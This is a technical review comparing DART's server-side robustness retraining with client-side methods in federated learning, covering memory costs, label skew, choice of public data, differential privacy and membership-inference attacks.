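During a training step, a device has to store the network's intermediate results until it has computed the gradients. With AugMix, it stores them for three versions of each image. If A is the share of FedAvg's memory use taken up by intermediate results, and F is the share taken up by everything else, such as the parameters, then F + A = 1. The measurement for FedAugMix gives F + 3A = 2.57, so A is about 0.79. For FedAFA, which processes two versions, this predicts a memory use of F + 2A = 1.79 times that of FedAvg, close to the measured 1.70.

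Training for fewer rounds takes fewer steps, which reduces the total time and energy. FedAugMix could match FedAvg's training time by running 38% as many rounds. But each step would still need 2.57 times as much memory, and a device without enough memory for one step cannot take part.

Smaller batches would help, although Bekdache and Shanbhag do not discuss them. With a third as many images per batch, the three versions take up about as much memory as the original batch. But small batches use the processor less efficiently and make the averages in the normalisation layers noisier.

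Clients could also train normally for most rounds and use AugMix only in the last few. Bekdache and Shanbhag reject this because it lowers accuracy and still needs the extra memory, but they don't report a test of it in any of their tables. It is worth testing because, in their experiments, a single DART run at the end of training gave most of the benefit of eight runs.

### Accuracy after full training

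The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10-C after 1,000 rounds.

| Method | Dirichlet parameter 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.5 | 69.6 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| FedAvg with DART | 77.4 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 32.9 |
| FedAFA | 80.6 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 41.5 |
| FedAugMix | 82.5 | 82.5 | 76.6 | 37.5 |
| FedPrime | 82.9 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 28.0 |
| FedProx | 72.7 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 56.7 |
| FedProx with DART | 79.0 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 58.7 |

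On nearly even data, FedAugMix gains 12.0 points over FedAvg, and DART gains 6.9. Both lose about one point of clean accuracy. On the less familiar corruptions of CIFAR-10-C-bar, FedAugMix reaches 76.9% and FedAvg with DART reaches 72.8%, so DART achieves about half of FedAugMix's gain.

Moderate label skew widens the gap between client-side training and DART. At a Dirichlet parameter of 1, FedAugMix still gains 11.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, while DART gains only 2.8 and loses more clean accuracy. Bekdache and Shanbhag report that client-side training has an average advantage of only 3 points when skew is low. The gap is about that size for FedProx with DART on nearly even data, but FedAvg with DART trails FedAugMix by 5.1 points on the same data and by 6.7 at a parameter of 10.

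FedPrime is hard to recommend. It has the highest robust accuracy on nearly even data, but only by 0.4 points, and its clean accuracy is 86.6%, compared with 89.3% for FedAugMix. FedAFA is a reasonable compromise for devices that can handle twice the normal training load but not three times.

### Accuracy when time is short

The ranking reverses in the test by Bekdache and Shanbhag that gave each client only about 1,000 seconds:

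| Network | Rounds completed with FedAugMix | FedAugMix, clean (%) | FedAugMix, robust (%) | FedAvg with DART, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27 | 72.22 | 65.97 | 75.85 |
| MobileNet | 43 | 76.30 | 68.41 | 75.73 |
| VGG-16 | 36 | 59.31 | 52.83 | 77.14 |

This doesn't contradict the results after full training. With ResNet-18, FedAvg completes 83 rounds in the time FedAugMix takes to complete 27, and the server can then run DART without using the clients' devices. After 27 rounds, the FedAugMix model still doesn't recognise objects well, even in clean images. Its accuracy drops by only 6 points on corrupted images, compared with 12 for FedAvg with DART, but its robust accuracy is lower than the 71.32% of FedAvg without any robust training.

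The test slightly favours DART. FedAugMix takes 2.6 times as long per batch as FedAvg, so it should have completed about 31 rounds in the time FedAvg completed 83, four more than it did. Those extra rounds would probably not have closed a gap of ten points.

FedAugMix catches up with DART when given more time. In a longer test with ResNet-18, DART was ahead for budgets below about 2,200 seconds per client or 25 kilojoules. At the pace of the equal-time test, 2,200 seconds is about 60 rounds of FedAugMix. A consortium of hospitals with proper workstations would easily exceed that, but phones that train only while charging and idle might not.

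Bekdache and Shanbhag also plot total training time with the server's work included, and DART still finishes sooner than the client-side methods. However, their plot extends only to roughly 40,000 training steps on the server. If the server uses batches of 64, that is about 50 passes over 50,000 public images, while the published settings allow up to 200 passes in each of five runs.

### Does DART win under extreme skew?

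FedProx with DART is more robust than all three client-side methods only at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and it is less robust than all three at 1. Bekdache and Shanbhag report more broadly that it is the most robust at higher levels of skew.

Even at 0.1, DART accounts for little of the lead over client-side methods. FedProx beats the best of them, FedAFA, by 17.2 points with DART and by 15.2 without it.

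The comparison is almost certainly unfair, because the server-side method uses FedProx and the client-side methods seem to use FedAvg. Bekdache and Shanbhag don't specify the client-side algorithm, but the results suggest FedAvg. At a parameter of 0.1, clean accuracy is 48.3 ± 13.0% for FedAFA and 44.2 ± 14.8% for FedAugMix, which is much closer to FedAvg's 49.0 ± 14.6% than to FedProx's 68.0 ± 1.3%. The memory figures are also too low to include the extra 30% that FedProx needs.

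When all four methods use FedAvg at this level of skew, FedAFA raises robust accuracy by 4.4 points and FedAugMix by 0.4, while DART lowers it by 4.2 and FedPrime by 9.1. The results vary so much between runs that this ranking is unreliable, but it gives no reason to prefer DART. The missing experiment, FedProx with AugMix on the clients, would be easy to run because both methods only change the clients' loss.

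### Robust training by only some of the clients

If a few clients have powerful computers, they could do the robust training for everyone. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method, FedRBN, for adversarial examples. Training against these takes a lot of computation because the client has to search for a harmful change to each image before training on it.

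FedRBN relies on the mean and variance stored in the network's normalisation layers. The well-resourced clients store one set of these statistics for clean images and another for attacked images. The other clients cannot compute the second set, so the server estimates it for each recipient by averaging the statistics of the well-resourced clients. Clients whose clean statistics are more similar to the recipient's get much more weight in this average. If two well-resourced clients have similarities of 0.95 and 0.93 to the recipient, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The recipient then trains on clean images using both its own statistics and the estimated ones.

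Hong and colleagues tested this with 50 clients that held images of digits in five different styles. Accuracy under attack was 62.0% when all clients trained against attacks and 55.8% when only 20% did, which took 39% as much computation. When 20% did so with ordinary averaging, accuracy was 42.6%. On larger images, which included photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, the 20% scheme reached 28.1%, compared with 35.7% when all clients trained against attacks.

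The idea might carry over to noise and blur, since AFA already uses separate normalisation layers for altered images. But it would save less computation, because AugMix takes only about 2.6 times as much as ordinary training, while adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much. FedRBN's extra loss also doubles the work of the weaker clients. If 20% of clients did 2.6 times the normal work and the rest did twice the normal work, the average would be 2.1 times, which is only a small saving. DART would still require much less work from the weaker clients.

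### Adapting the model to each test image

Clients can also leave training as it is and adjust the model when they use it. In *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, Jiang and Lin (2022) give each client two final layers on top of a shared network, a global one and a personal one that the client trains on its own data. For each new image, their method FedTHE adjusts a single number, the weight used to mix the two layers' outputs, without needing a label. It favours a confident prediction and the layer whose training data had features more like those of the image. FedTHE+ then updates the whole network for that image so that it makes a confident prediction that holds across altered copies of the image.

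The table shows accuracy (%) for a small network on CIFAR-10 at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The test images in the first two columns have the same mix of classes as the client's training data.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Other clients' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| FedAvg, updated for each test image | 67.5 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| FedAvg, fine-tuned by each client | 87.8 | 80.9 | 32.6 |
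| FedTHE | 89.6 | 81.6 | 57.1 |
| FedTHE+ | 90.6 | 82.7 | 58.3 |

Most of the improvement on corrupted images comes from fine-tuning the model on each client's own data, which adds 28.8 points. A client that sees mainly two or three classes has an easier task than telling all ten apart, so these scores are not comparable with DART's. Updating the global model for each test image adds only 1.9 points on corrupted images, and 0.7 at a Dirichlet parameter of 1.

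Personalisation is still the more promising approach where DART fails. A hospital that treats only a few conditions mainly needs a model that recognises those. Simple fine-tuning is risky because accuracy on other clients' images falls to 32.6%, but FedTHE avoids much of this loss with little extra computation. FedTHE+ gains about one more point but needs a training step for every prediction, which may be acceptable for a few scans a day but not for a video camera.

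*FedSDWC* (2025), a more recent method that aims to learn features that stay reliable when conditions change, suggests there is room for improvement. The paper compares 11 federated methods under 20 types of corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, FedSDWC's median accuracy across the corruptions was 61.9%, compared with 34.3% for FedAvg.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

The server could do its robust training before the first round instead of after the last. It would train a model on public images, or download one that is already robust, and the clients would then fine-tune it on their own data. This adds no computation or communication for the clients if the network stays the same size.

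Fine-tuning on clean images may undo some of the robustness. Jiang and Lin draw on a theoretical result by Kumar and colleagues about a simple linear model. For example, suppose a pre-trained model computes v × (b1 × x1 + b2 × x2), where b1 and b2 are the early layers' weights and v is the final layer's weight. All three weights start at 1. The correct output for the clients' task is 2 × (x1 + x2), and x2 is zero in all their clean images.

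If the clients train all the weights in small steps, v and b1 both rise to about 1.41, because their product has to be 2. The weight b2 stays at 1, since no training image involves x2. For a corrupted image with x1 = x2 = 1, the model gives 1.41 × (1.41 + 1) = 3.41 instead of 4. If the clients train only v, it rises to 2 and the model correctly gives 4. A common remedy is therefore to train the final layer first and then the rest of the network.

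Training only the final layer also saves memory, because the device does not have to store the earlier layers' intermediate results. It works well only if the pre-trained features suit the task. For example, features learned from holiday photographs may not suit CT scans.

The evidence that pre-training helps with noise and blur is less direct than the evidence for AugMix. Fang and colleagues list pre-training among the main ways to make models robust. In the 2019 paper they cite, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found large benefits for adversarial examples and for training data with wrong labels, but they did not test blurred or noisy images. An operator could start from a pre-trained model and also run DART after the final round, when no client will train the model again.

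## Which public dataset is good enough, and what if there is none?

If the clients hold everyday photographs, almost any large dataset of other everyday photographs seems to be good enough. Computer-generated pictures also work, but they improve robust accuracy less and reduce clean accuracy more. DART's published tests don't cover public images that look very different from the clients' images, such as holiday photographs on the server when the clients hold CT scans.

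### Two datasets in several sizes

In *FedERL*, another version of the DART paper, Bekdache and Shanbhag (2026) kept CIFAR-10 on the clients and varied the server's images, using CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 categories).

| Server's images | Number | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 91.72 | 80.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 91.98 | 80.72 |
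| Tiny ImageNet | 25,000 | 91.97 | 80.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50,000 | 92.03 | 80.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 75,000 | 92.53 | 81.82 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 92.48 | 81.64 |

The table does not include the untreated model. In the test that removed one loss at a time, the untreated model's robust accuracy was 75.1% and DART's was 80.8%, almost the same as DART's result with 50,000 CIFAR-100 images in this table. If the two tests had the same set-up, every dataset in the table raises robust accuracy by 5.0 to 6.7 points.

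At equal size, the two datasets give results within 0.3 points of each other. In the main experiments, DART's robust accuracy varied by about 0.9 points between runs on nearly even data, so this difference is too small to show that either dataset is better.

Going from 25,000 to 75,000 Tiny ImageNet images adds 1.4 points. This gain is more likely to be real, but the greater variety of images may not be the cause. Each pass over the larger set has three times as many training steps, and DART's early stopping counts passes. A server with fewer images might get the same improvement by training for more passes. An operator who already has 25,000 suitable images therefore has little reason to look for more. The test doesn't show how well DART would work for a hospital group that can find only 500 public scans.

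### How demanding was the test?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of one large collection of tiny pictures from the web, so their images have the same size and much the same style. Their categories differ, but many are closely related. For example, CIFAR-100 has wolves and buses, while CIFAR-10 has dogs and trucks.

Tiny ImageNet has a different origin, but its categories overlap with the clients' classes. About 20 of the 200 are kinds of dog, cat, frog, bird or car, such as golden retrievers and sports cars. Lin and colleagues removed overlapping classes in one test of FedDF, but Bekdache and Shanbhag do not mention doing so. The overlap may have helped Tiny ImageNet while the shared origin helped CIFAR-100, which would hide the harm of using less similar images. Repeating the test without the 20 categories would show whether the overlap matters.

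Swapping the datasets made the experiment harder in one respect, because the server's public dataset had only ten classes while the clients' task had 100. Bekdache and Shanbhag report that DART raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1, averaged over training times of up to about 2,000 seconds per client. With CIFAR-10 on the clients, it raised robust accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6. The narrower public dataset may explain the difference, but so may the harder task, which produces a less accurate teacher.

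Medical scans or satellite images would be a much harder test. A CT scan is grey, has no foreground object and differs from other scans only in small details of texture. A model trained on scans might give nearly the same probabilities for every holiday photograph. The distillation loss would then do little to stop the student from ignoring the image. Weak teachers probably cause the same problem under extreme label skew.

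The server can check for this before retraining. It runs the teacher on the public images, averages the probabilities, and computes

spread = average over images of KL(teacher's probabilities for the image ‖ average probabilities).

The spread is the lowest distillation loss that a student can reach if it gives the same answer for every image. It is zero if the teacher also gives the same answer for every image, and at most ln 10, or about 2.3, for ten classes. In the earlier examples, it was about 0.007 for the weak teacher and 0.46 for the confident one. The check needs no labels or help from clients, so an operator could use it to rule out a clearly unsuitable dataset. A high spread would not prove that robustness carries over to the clients' images.

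### Generated images

An operator can always find ordinary photographs, so "no public data" usually means no public data like the clients'. One possible solution is to generate such data, which Bekdache and Shanbhag tested with BigGAN, an image generator from 2018. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the second network learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones. Training pushes the generator to make pictures that the second network classifies as real, so its pictures come to resemble the training images.

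With a Dirichlet parameter of 100, DART with BigGAN pictures raised robust accuracy from 70.8% to 73.7%. With a parameter of 10, it rose from 70.1% to 74.9%. The table compares these changes with those from real CIFAR-100 photographs in the main experiments:

| Server's images | Dirichlet parameter | Change in robust accuracy (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | +6.9 | −1.1 |
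| BigGAN pictures | 100 | +2.9 | −3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 10 | +6.2 | −1.2 |
| BigGAN pictures | 10 | +4.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the pictures generated by BigGAN give about 60% of the accuracy gain on corrupted images that real photographs give, and almost three times the loss on clean ones. DART therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 15% of the images in use are corrupted when the server has real photographs, and more than about 46% when it has generated pictures. The generated pictures also did better on the more skewed data, the reverse of the usual pattern, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the results include no measure of spread.

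Bekdache and Shanbhag do not say what the generator's training images were, and the meaning of the result depends on it:

- If they were CIFAR-10 images, the generator had learned from the clients' kind of data, and the test would not show that a server can manage without such data.
- If they were CIFAR-100 images, the server could have used the real photographs and got a better result.
- If they came from the full ImageNet collection, on which BigGAN's developers trained it, they included many dogs, birds, ships and trucks.

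In each case someone had a large set of real photographs. A consortium with no public scans would likewise need a generator trained by someone who had scans. Generated images are therefore most useful when another organisation has suitable data and is allowed to share a generator but not the data itself.

The evidence on text has the same problem. Xiao and Liu had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write product reviews for the server to use in place of real public ones. With these reviews, the global model's F1 score on unfamiliar product categories was 80.6, compared with 82.9 with real reviews. But they showed the language model real examples and restricted it to words that occur in the real public reviews. Without the vocabulary restriction, the score was 77.7.

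A newer generator might narrow the gap for images. According to Freire and colleagues, diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually produce more realistic images than GANs. A server that knows the names of the clients' classes could also prompt a text-to-image model for pictures of them. This would work better for common subjects such as frogs than for rare tumours, which may be missing from the model's training data.

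### Images made from the clients' models

The server could also make images from the global model itself, using a technique called deep inversion. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

−ln(probability of a chosen class) + λ1 × mismatch in layer statistics + λ2 × roughness.

The first term makes the model recognise the chosen class in the image. The second compares the signals inside the network with the means and variances stored in its normalisation layers, which summarise the clients' training images. The third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms. The method needs only the averaged model, so it would work under secure aggregation. But each image takes many steps to make, and Freire and colleagues warn that the images tend to lack variety. Only one of the 51 studies in their review used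 this method.

*TrajSyn*, the defence against adversarial examples, instead derives its images from the sequence of model updates. Both techniques produce images that carry information about private data, unlike a collection of unrelated photographs.

Some independent evidence suggests that imperfect server data can be good enough. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) found that training on the server improved accuracy even when its dataset was small, and that the data could be synthetic and unlike the clients'. However, their method protects against malicious clients, not corrupted inputs.

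### What other studies show about public data

Freire and colleagues reviewed studies of federated distillation published between 2020 and 2025. In most of these studies, clients share their predictions on a common set of reference data. Of the 51 studies, 10 (20%) use only an existing public dataset, while 77% use generated, other synthetic or mixed data. The reviewers interpret this as a decisive move away from assuming that a suitable public dataset exists.

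The 20% probably understates how common public data is. The review included only studies whose abstracts mentioned a term such as "synthetic data", "GAN" or "proxy", so the search favoured synthetic data. The review acknowledges that the search also missed the study by Shao and colleagues, which uses unlabelled reference images.

Only 8 studies (16%) explicitly deal with reference data that does not match the clients' data. The rest assume that it covers whatever the clients hold. Although 43 studies claim that better reference data leads to better results, only 14 (27% of the total) support the claim with an experiment or a correlation. Diversity is the quality that studies name most often, but almost none of them measure it. The literature therefore offers operators no tested score for choosing between two public datasets.

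Results that depend on generated data are also hard to check. None of the 51 studies released its full set of synthetic reference data, and using another generator or retraining the same one would produce different images.

### Why public data fails under extreme skew

According to Freire and colleagues, methods that use public reference data work reasonably well under moderate skew but "collapse at extreme skew". They cite no particular study for this, but experiments by Shao and colleagues show such a collapse and suggest that the images are not the cause.

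Shao and colleagues took their reference images from the same dataset as the clients' images, so the two matched closely. In FedMD, an established method, clients learn from the average of everyone's predictions on the reference images. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, FedMD reached 84.3% accuracy when each client held images from two classes, but only 15.8% when each held images from one. In the one-class case, Shao and colleagues' selective method reached about 80% with the same reference images, so the clients' one-sided predictions probably caused FedMD's drop.

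The same group tested a medical task with four clients, each holding chest X-rays from one or two of three classes (healthy, COVID-19 and other infections). The public reference set had 1,500 unlabelled X-rays covering all three classes. Even with this ideal public data, some existing methods did worse than clients that trained alone. Better public images are therefore unlikely to make DART work under extreme skew, where its teacher is the average of similarly one-sided models.

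### Selecting relevant images

With moderate skew, an operator might still gain by using only the best part of a public dataset. DPS-FD, the method of Xiao and Liu from August 2026, looks for relevant samples. Each client runs its model on its private data and averages the internal features. It then scores every public sample by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of features point in the same direction:

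similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

If a client's average features are (3, 4), a public sample with features (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and one with features (4, −3) scores 0. Each client picks the 25,000 samples with the highest scores. The server picks the 35,000 that score highest against the average of the public data. Training uses every sample that a client or the server picked, and the selection starts over each round.

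The F1 score rose from 81.4 to 82.9 with this selection, but it is doubtful how much of the gain came from choosing relevant samples. Communication fell only to 98.3% of its previous level, so by Xiao and Liu's formula, about 98% of the public reviews must have remained in use. A stricter selection, with 15,000 samples for each client and for the server, kept about 90% and scored slightly lower, at 82.6. Xiao and Liu conclude that some difficult samples are worth keeping because they help the model learn the boundaries between classes.

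### Discarding ambiguous images

Shao and colleagues' method, Selective-FD, removes misleading predictions in two places. One is the client, which builds a filter from its private images and withholds its prediction for any public image that differs too much from them. The client sets the filter's threshold using private images it held back. At a setting of 0.25, the filter would reject a quarter of those held-back images, so it also rejects some public images that resemble the client's own.

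The server then averages the remaining predictions and drops images whose average is uncertain. For example, if one client predicts (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another predicts (0, 0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), so a server that requires a highest probability of at least 0.5 would drop the image. If either filter is too strict, too few images remain and accuracy falls.

The benefit of Selective-FD depends on how much the mix of classes differs between clients. When all clients had the same mix of CIFAR-10 classes, Selective-FD reached 86.1% accuracy and the best existing method reached 86.9%. An operator whose clients hold similar data can therefore do without Selective-FD.

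### Which kind of selection keeps DART free for clients?

The server could apply its half of DART or DPS-FD without involving the clients. For DART, it would drop public images for which the teacher's highest probability is low, much as the error bound suggests. This might not help, because uncertain images are often those whose predicted class changes after a small alteration, and the model can learn most from these through the consistency loss. The server half of DPS-FD favours typical public images, which may not resemble the clients' images.

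The parts of both methods that run on clients need private data, so using them would end DART's main advantage of adding no work for clients. Xiao and Liu call the overhead of their selection negligible. That is fair for their system, because its clients already run their models on the public data to share predictions, but DART's clients never see the public images.

In DART's main experiments, a client trains on about 500 images in each of 100 rounds, or 50,000 in total. Running a network on an image takes about a third as many calculations as training on it, so scoring 50,000 public images once would add roughly a third to the client's total computation. Scoring them in every round, as DPS-FD does, would add about 33 times the original total, far more than training with AugMix on the clients. Downloading the images is a smaller problem, since they take up about 154 MB, less than four copies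 of the ResNet-18.

If client-side selection proves useful, a consortium could do it once, shortly before the final DART run. A few well-equipped clients could also score the images for everyone, but their choice would reflect only their own data.

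## Does retraining on the server keep the clients' data private?

DART requires the clients to send the server only what they already send in ordinary federated training. It does not make that training private, so any information the clients' updates would otherwise leak still leaks.

Bekdache and Shanbhag write that the public dataset is independent of client data and "therefore preserves privacy". This is true of the retraining step, which uses only the averaged model and the public images. The privacy of the whole system depends on the federated training. Bekdache and Shanbhag do not discuss differential privacy or secure aggregation, and test no attacks.

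### Why retraining cannot weaken differential privacy

If the federated training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, it limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. The same limit applies to anything the server computes from that model without using the private data again, a property known as post-processing.

Let M(D) be the averaged model that results from the clients' data D, and let R be a run of DART. Fix the public images and all the random choices in the run, such as AugMix's alterations. R then turns each averaged model into exactly one retrained model. For any set T of retrained models, let S be the set of averaged models that R turns into a member of T. Then

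Pr[R(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[R(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

The random choices do not depend on the clients' data, so the inequality also holds on average over them.

For example, suppose federated training can produce only three averaged models, A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if a certain patient's scan is in the data, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 if it is not. Model A is then 1.67 times as likely with the scan as without it. If DART turns both A and B into the same retrained model, that model's probability is 0.8 with the scan and 0.7 without it, a ratio of only 1.14. Retraining can weaken the evidence about the patient but cannot strengthen it. In a real run, two different averaged models would probably almost never become the same retrained model, so an operator should not count on any weakening.

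The proof fails if private data influences the retraining in some other way. For example, clients might report their validation accuracy to help the server choose a loss weight, or they might score the public images for relevance. These reports and scores need their own noise and use up part of the total ε. DART's early stopping is safe because it uses only public images. If the server adds the noise, it has to do so before running DART, because nobody has worked out how much one record can change the retrained model.

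### Retraining between rounds

After every DART run except the last, the clients go on to train a model that the server has changed. The guarantee still holds. Take two rounds with δ = 0, and let w1 and w2 be the averaged models they produce. The clients start the second round from R(w1), so

Pr[w1 and w2 | D] = Pr[w1 | D] × Pr[w2 | D, starting from R(w1)].

Replacing D with D′ multiplies the first factor by at most e^ε1 and the second by at most e^ε2, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε1 + ε2), the same bound as without DART. These bounds hold because the cap on each record's influence and the amount of noise don't depend on the model the clients start from.

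If the clients and server add no noise, training has no differential privacy guarantee with a finite ε, and DART cannot create one. The server also receives the clients' updates before it runs DART, so retraining cannot protect the information those updates have already revealed.

Differential privacy could make DART less effective, because its noise weakens the teacher. No published experiment combines the two. Private training can severely reduce accuracy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a model trained privately from scratch that reached 39.2% on ImageNet at ε = 8, compared with at least 86.7% for the best non-private model. Another model, pre-trained on 4 billion public web images, reached 86.8% at ε = 1. A consortium that wants both privacy and robustness would therefore probably do better to start from a pre-trained model.

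### Why DART works with secure aggregation

DART needs only the average of the clients' models, which the server can compute from the sum that secure aggregation reveals. Other methods need more:

| Method | What the server needs | Works with basic secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| DART | The averaged model | Yes |
| FedMD | The average of the clients' predictions | In principle |
| FedDF | Each client's model | No |
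| Cronus | Each client's predictions, to limit the effect of outliers | No |
| FedAgain | Each client's model, to measure how far it has moved | No |

FedDF cannot use the averaged model instead, because averaging the clients' weights is not the same as averaging their outputs. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. For an input of 1, a client with a weight of 2 outputs 2 and a client with a weight of −2 outputs 0, so their average output is 1. The averaged model has a weight of 0, so it outputs 0.

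DART requires the server to read the average. Some systems encrypt updates so that the server can add them up but cannot read even the total, and DART could not run on such a server.

### Attacks on shared predictions

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) showed in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* that the predictions clients share in federated distillation can reveal private information. They attacked three systems, FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus, each with ten clients. In their attacks, the server follows the training procedure but chooses the public images and studies the clients' predictions.

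The server estimates a client's mix of classes by averaging the client's predicted probabilities over many public images. This works because a model gives higher probabilities to the classes that were most common in its training data. In a preliminary test, Shi and colleagues trained a model on data with too many cats and trucks. For pictures of horses, its average probabilities were 0.57 for horse, 0.22 for cat and 0.07 for truck.

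With CIFAR-10 on the clients and CIFAR-100 as the public dataset, the attack's largest error in estimating class shares for DS-FL was 13 percentage points at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 (skewed data), compared with 51 points for random guesses. At a parameter of 10 (nearly even data), the errors were 6 and 12 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the attack works better on even data, but there is less to discover in such data. If each class makes up about 10% of every client's data, a server that guesses 10% for every class is nearly right without an attack. The estimates also matter more when the data is skewed. *Whispers of Data* (2025) lists institutional preferences and the traits of whole groups among the things such an attack can expose.

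Shi and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which the server tries to determine whether a client trained on an image the server already has. The server hides the image among the public ones. The client returns a probability p for the correct class, and the server computes the score ln(p / (1 − p)) and compares it with the scores of reference models that did not train on the image. If p is 0.98, the score is 3.89. If the reference models average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a model that had not trained on the image would score this high only about once in 700 times, so the client probably trained on it.

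The server can use other clients with a similar class mix as reference models. If the clients differ too much, it can create reference models by distilling 32 student models from the target client's predictions. The table shows how many of the client's training images the distillation version detected while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. Guessing would detect 1%. The clients' images came from CIFAR-10 and the public images from CIFAR-100.

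| System | Dirichlet parameter 10 (%) | 1 (%) | 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-FL | 34.6 | 25.9 | 11.3 |
| Cronus | 28.3 | 19.3 | 5.6 |
| FedMD | 11.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

A positive result is more reliable when more of the images the server tests were in the client's data. At the DS-FL rate of 34.6%, 97% of the flags would be correct if half the candidate images were in the client's data, but only about 26% would be if one in 100 were. These figures come from the first round of shared training, and this version of the attack weakened in later rounds before levelling off. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, the attack rarely did much better than guessing.

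Adding noise stopped the membership attack but made the model much less accurate. In a separate test on DS-FL, with other clients as reference models, the attack's detection rate fell from 15.8% without noise to 1.3% with the most noise, while accuracy fell from 59.1% to 21.3%. Even with the most noise, ε was 231, which is far too large to give a meaningful theoretical guarantee of privacy.

### Does DART avoid these attacks?

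In DART, the server runs the global model on the public images itself. Clients never receive public images or send predictions, so the server cannot send them a test image disguised as a public one.

However, clients in ordinary federated averaging send their whole models, which reveal more than predictions do. Without secure aggregation, the server could run each client's model on any image and carry out both attacks without the client's involvement. Shi and colleagues consider predictions safer than model updates, and cite an earlier attack on federated learning that identified training images with 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Shao and colleagues argue similarly, and add that sending only the top class protects privacy better than sending all the probabilities.

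DART is not necessarily more private than federated distillation. With secure aggregation, the server can attack only the averaged model, which makes it harder to link an image to a particular hospital. The server may still be able to tell that one of the hospitals trained on the image.

### Does the retrained model reveal more than the original?

Nobody appears to have tested whether DART changes how much a model reveals about its training data. But anyone who has the averaged model, the public images and the DART code can run DART themselves, so they cannot learn more about the clients' data from the retrained model than they could from the averaged model. This is true even without differential privacy.

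This argument has two gaps. It does not cover users who can only send images to the finished model and see its predictions, since they cannot run DART on a model they do not have. Their attacks might work better or worse after retraining. The argument also compares each retrained model only with its own teacher. If DART is run early, the clients then train from a different starting point, and without differential privacy nothing rules out that their later updates reveal more about their data.

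Shi and colleagues found that distilled students often differed from their teacher on the teacher's training images, which suggests that they had not copied everything it had memorised. But some of the information survives distillation. When a client refused to give predictions for its own training images, the server distilled a student from the client's other predictions and queried the student instead. The attack still detected 4.5% of training images at a 1% false alarm rate, down from about 20% but well above the 1% expected from guessing.

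Those students learned only from the teacher's predictions. DART's student starts as a copy of its teacher, so it probably keeps more of what the teacher memorised.

The effect of the consistency loss is harder to predict. By making predictions steadier, it could either narrow or widen the gap between the model's predictions on images it trained on and its predictions on other images. DART at least applies this loss only to public images, whereas AugMix on the clients trains on three versions of every private image. A researcher could test the effect of retraining by running the same membership attack on the averaged model and on the retrained one.

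### The people in the public dataset

Differential privacy in the federated training does not protect the people in the public images. If a patient's scan is in both a hospital's data and the public dataset, the guarantee covers only the hospital's copy.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that data can be publicly accessible and still sensitive. They criticize training a model on web data first and then fine-tuning it privately. In one of their examples, the language model GPT-2 could complete a man's phone number, which he had posted years earlier alongside technical documents. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 with a very small ε, advertise the result as private, and still expose his number. They fear that such cases would make people distrust differential privacy even where it protects all the data, as in a census.

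They answer several objections. One is that the harm came from publishing the number, not from training on it. They reply that a model spreads information into new settings, which does harm even if the information was already public, just as compiling a stranger's scattered personal details does. Another objection is that companies could explain the guarantee better. They doubt this because people already find differential privacy hard to understand, even without having to distinguish protected from unprotected data.

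*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) is more favourable to public pre-training and points to language models that lost only a little performance when fine-tuned privately. In an updated version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues discuss later work that got good results on chest X-rays after pre-training on public images. These results answer their separate doubt about whether public data helps with specialised tasks, but not the objection about consent.

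The objection applies less strongly to DART. A classifier with ten classes outputs ten probabilities, so it cannot reproduce a phone number or a photograph. An attacker might still learn that a picture was in the public dataset, but that reveals little if anyone can download the dataset. The more serious issue is whether the people in the pictures agreed to this use.

The people pictured in the datasets used in DART's experiments generally did not consent to being included. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT collected automatically. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, point out that 23% of its 79 million images, or about 18 million, contain people, and count none as consensual. They also found racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), it also contained pornographic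 pictures taken without consent.

MIT withdrew the collection in 2020. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the collection's creators said that checking it by hand could not guarantee the removal of all offensive content, because it was too large and its images were too small. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. The statement did not mention the two CIFAR datasets, which remain in wide use.

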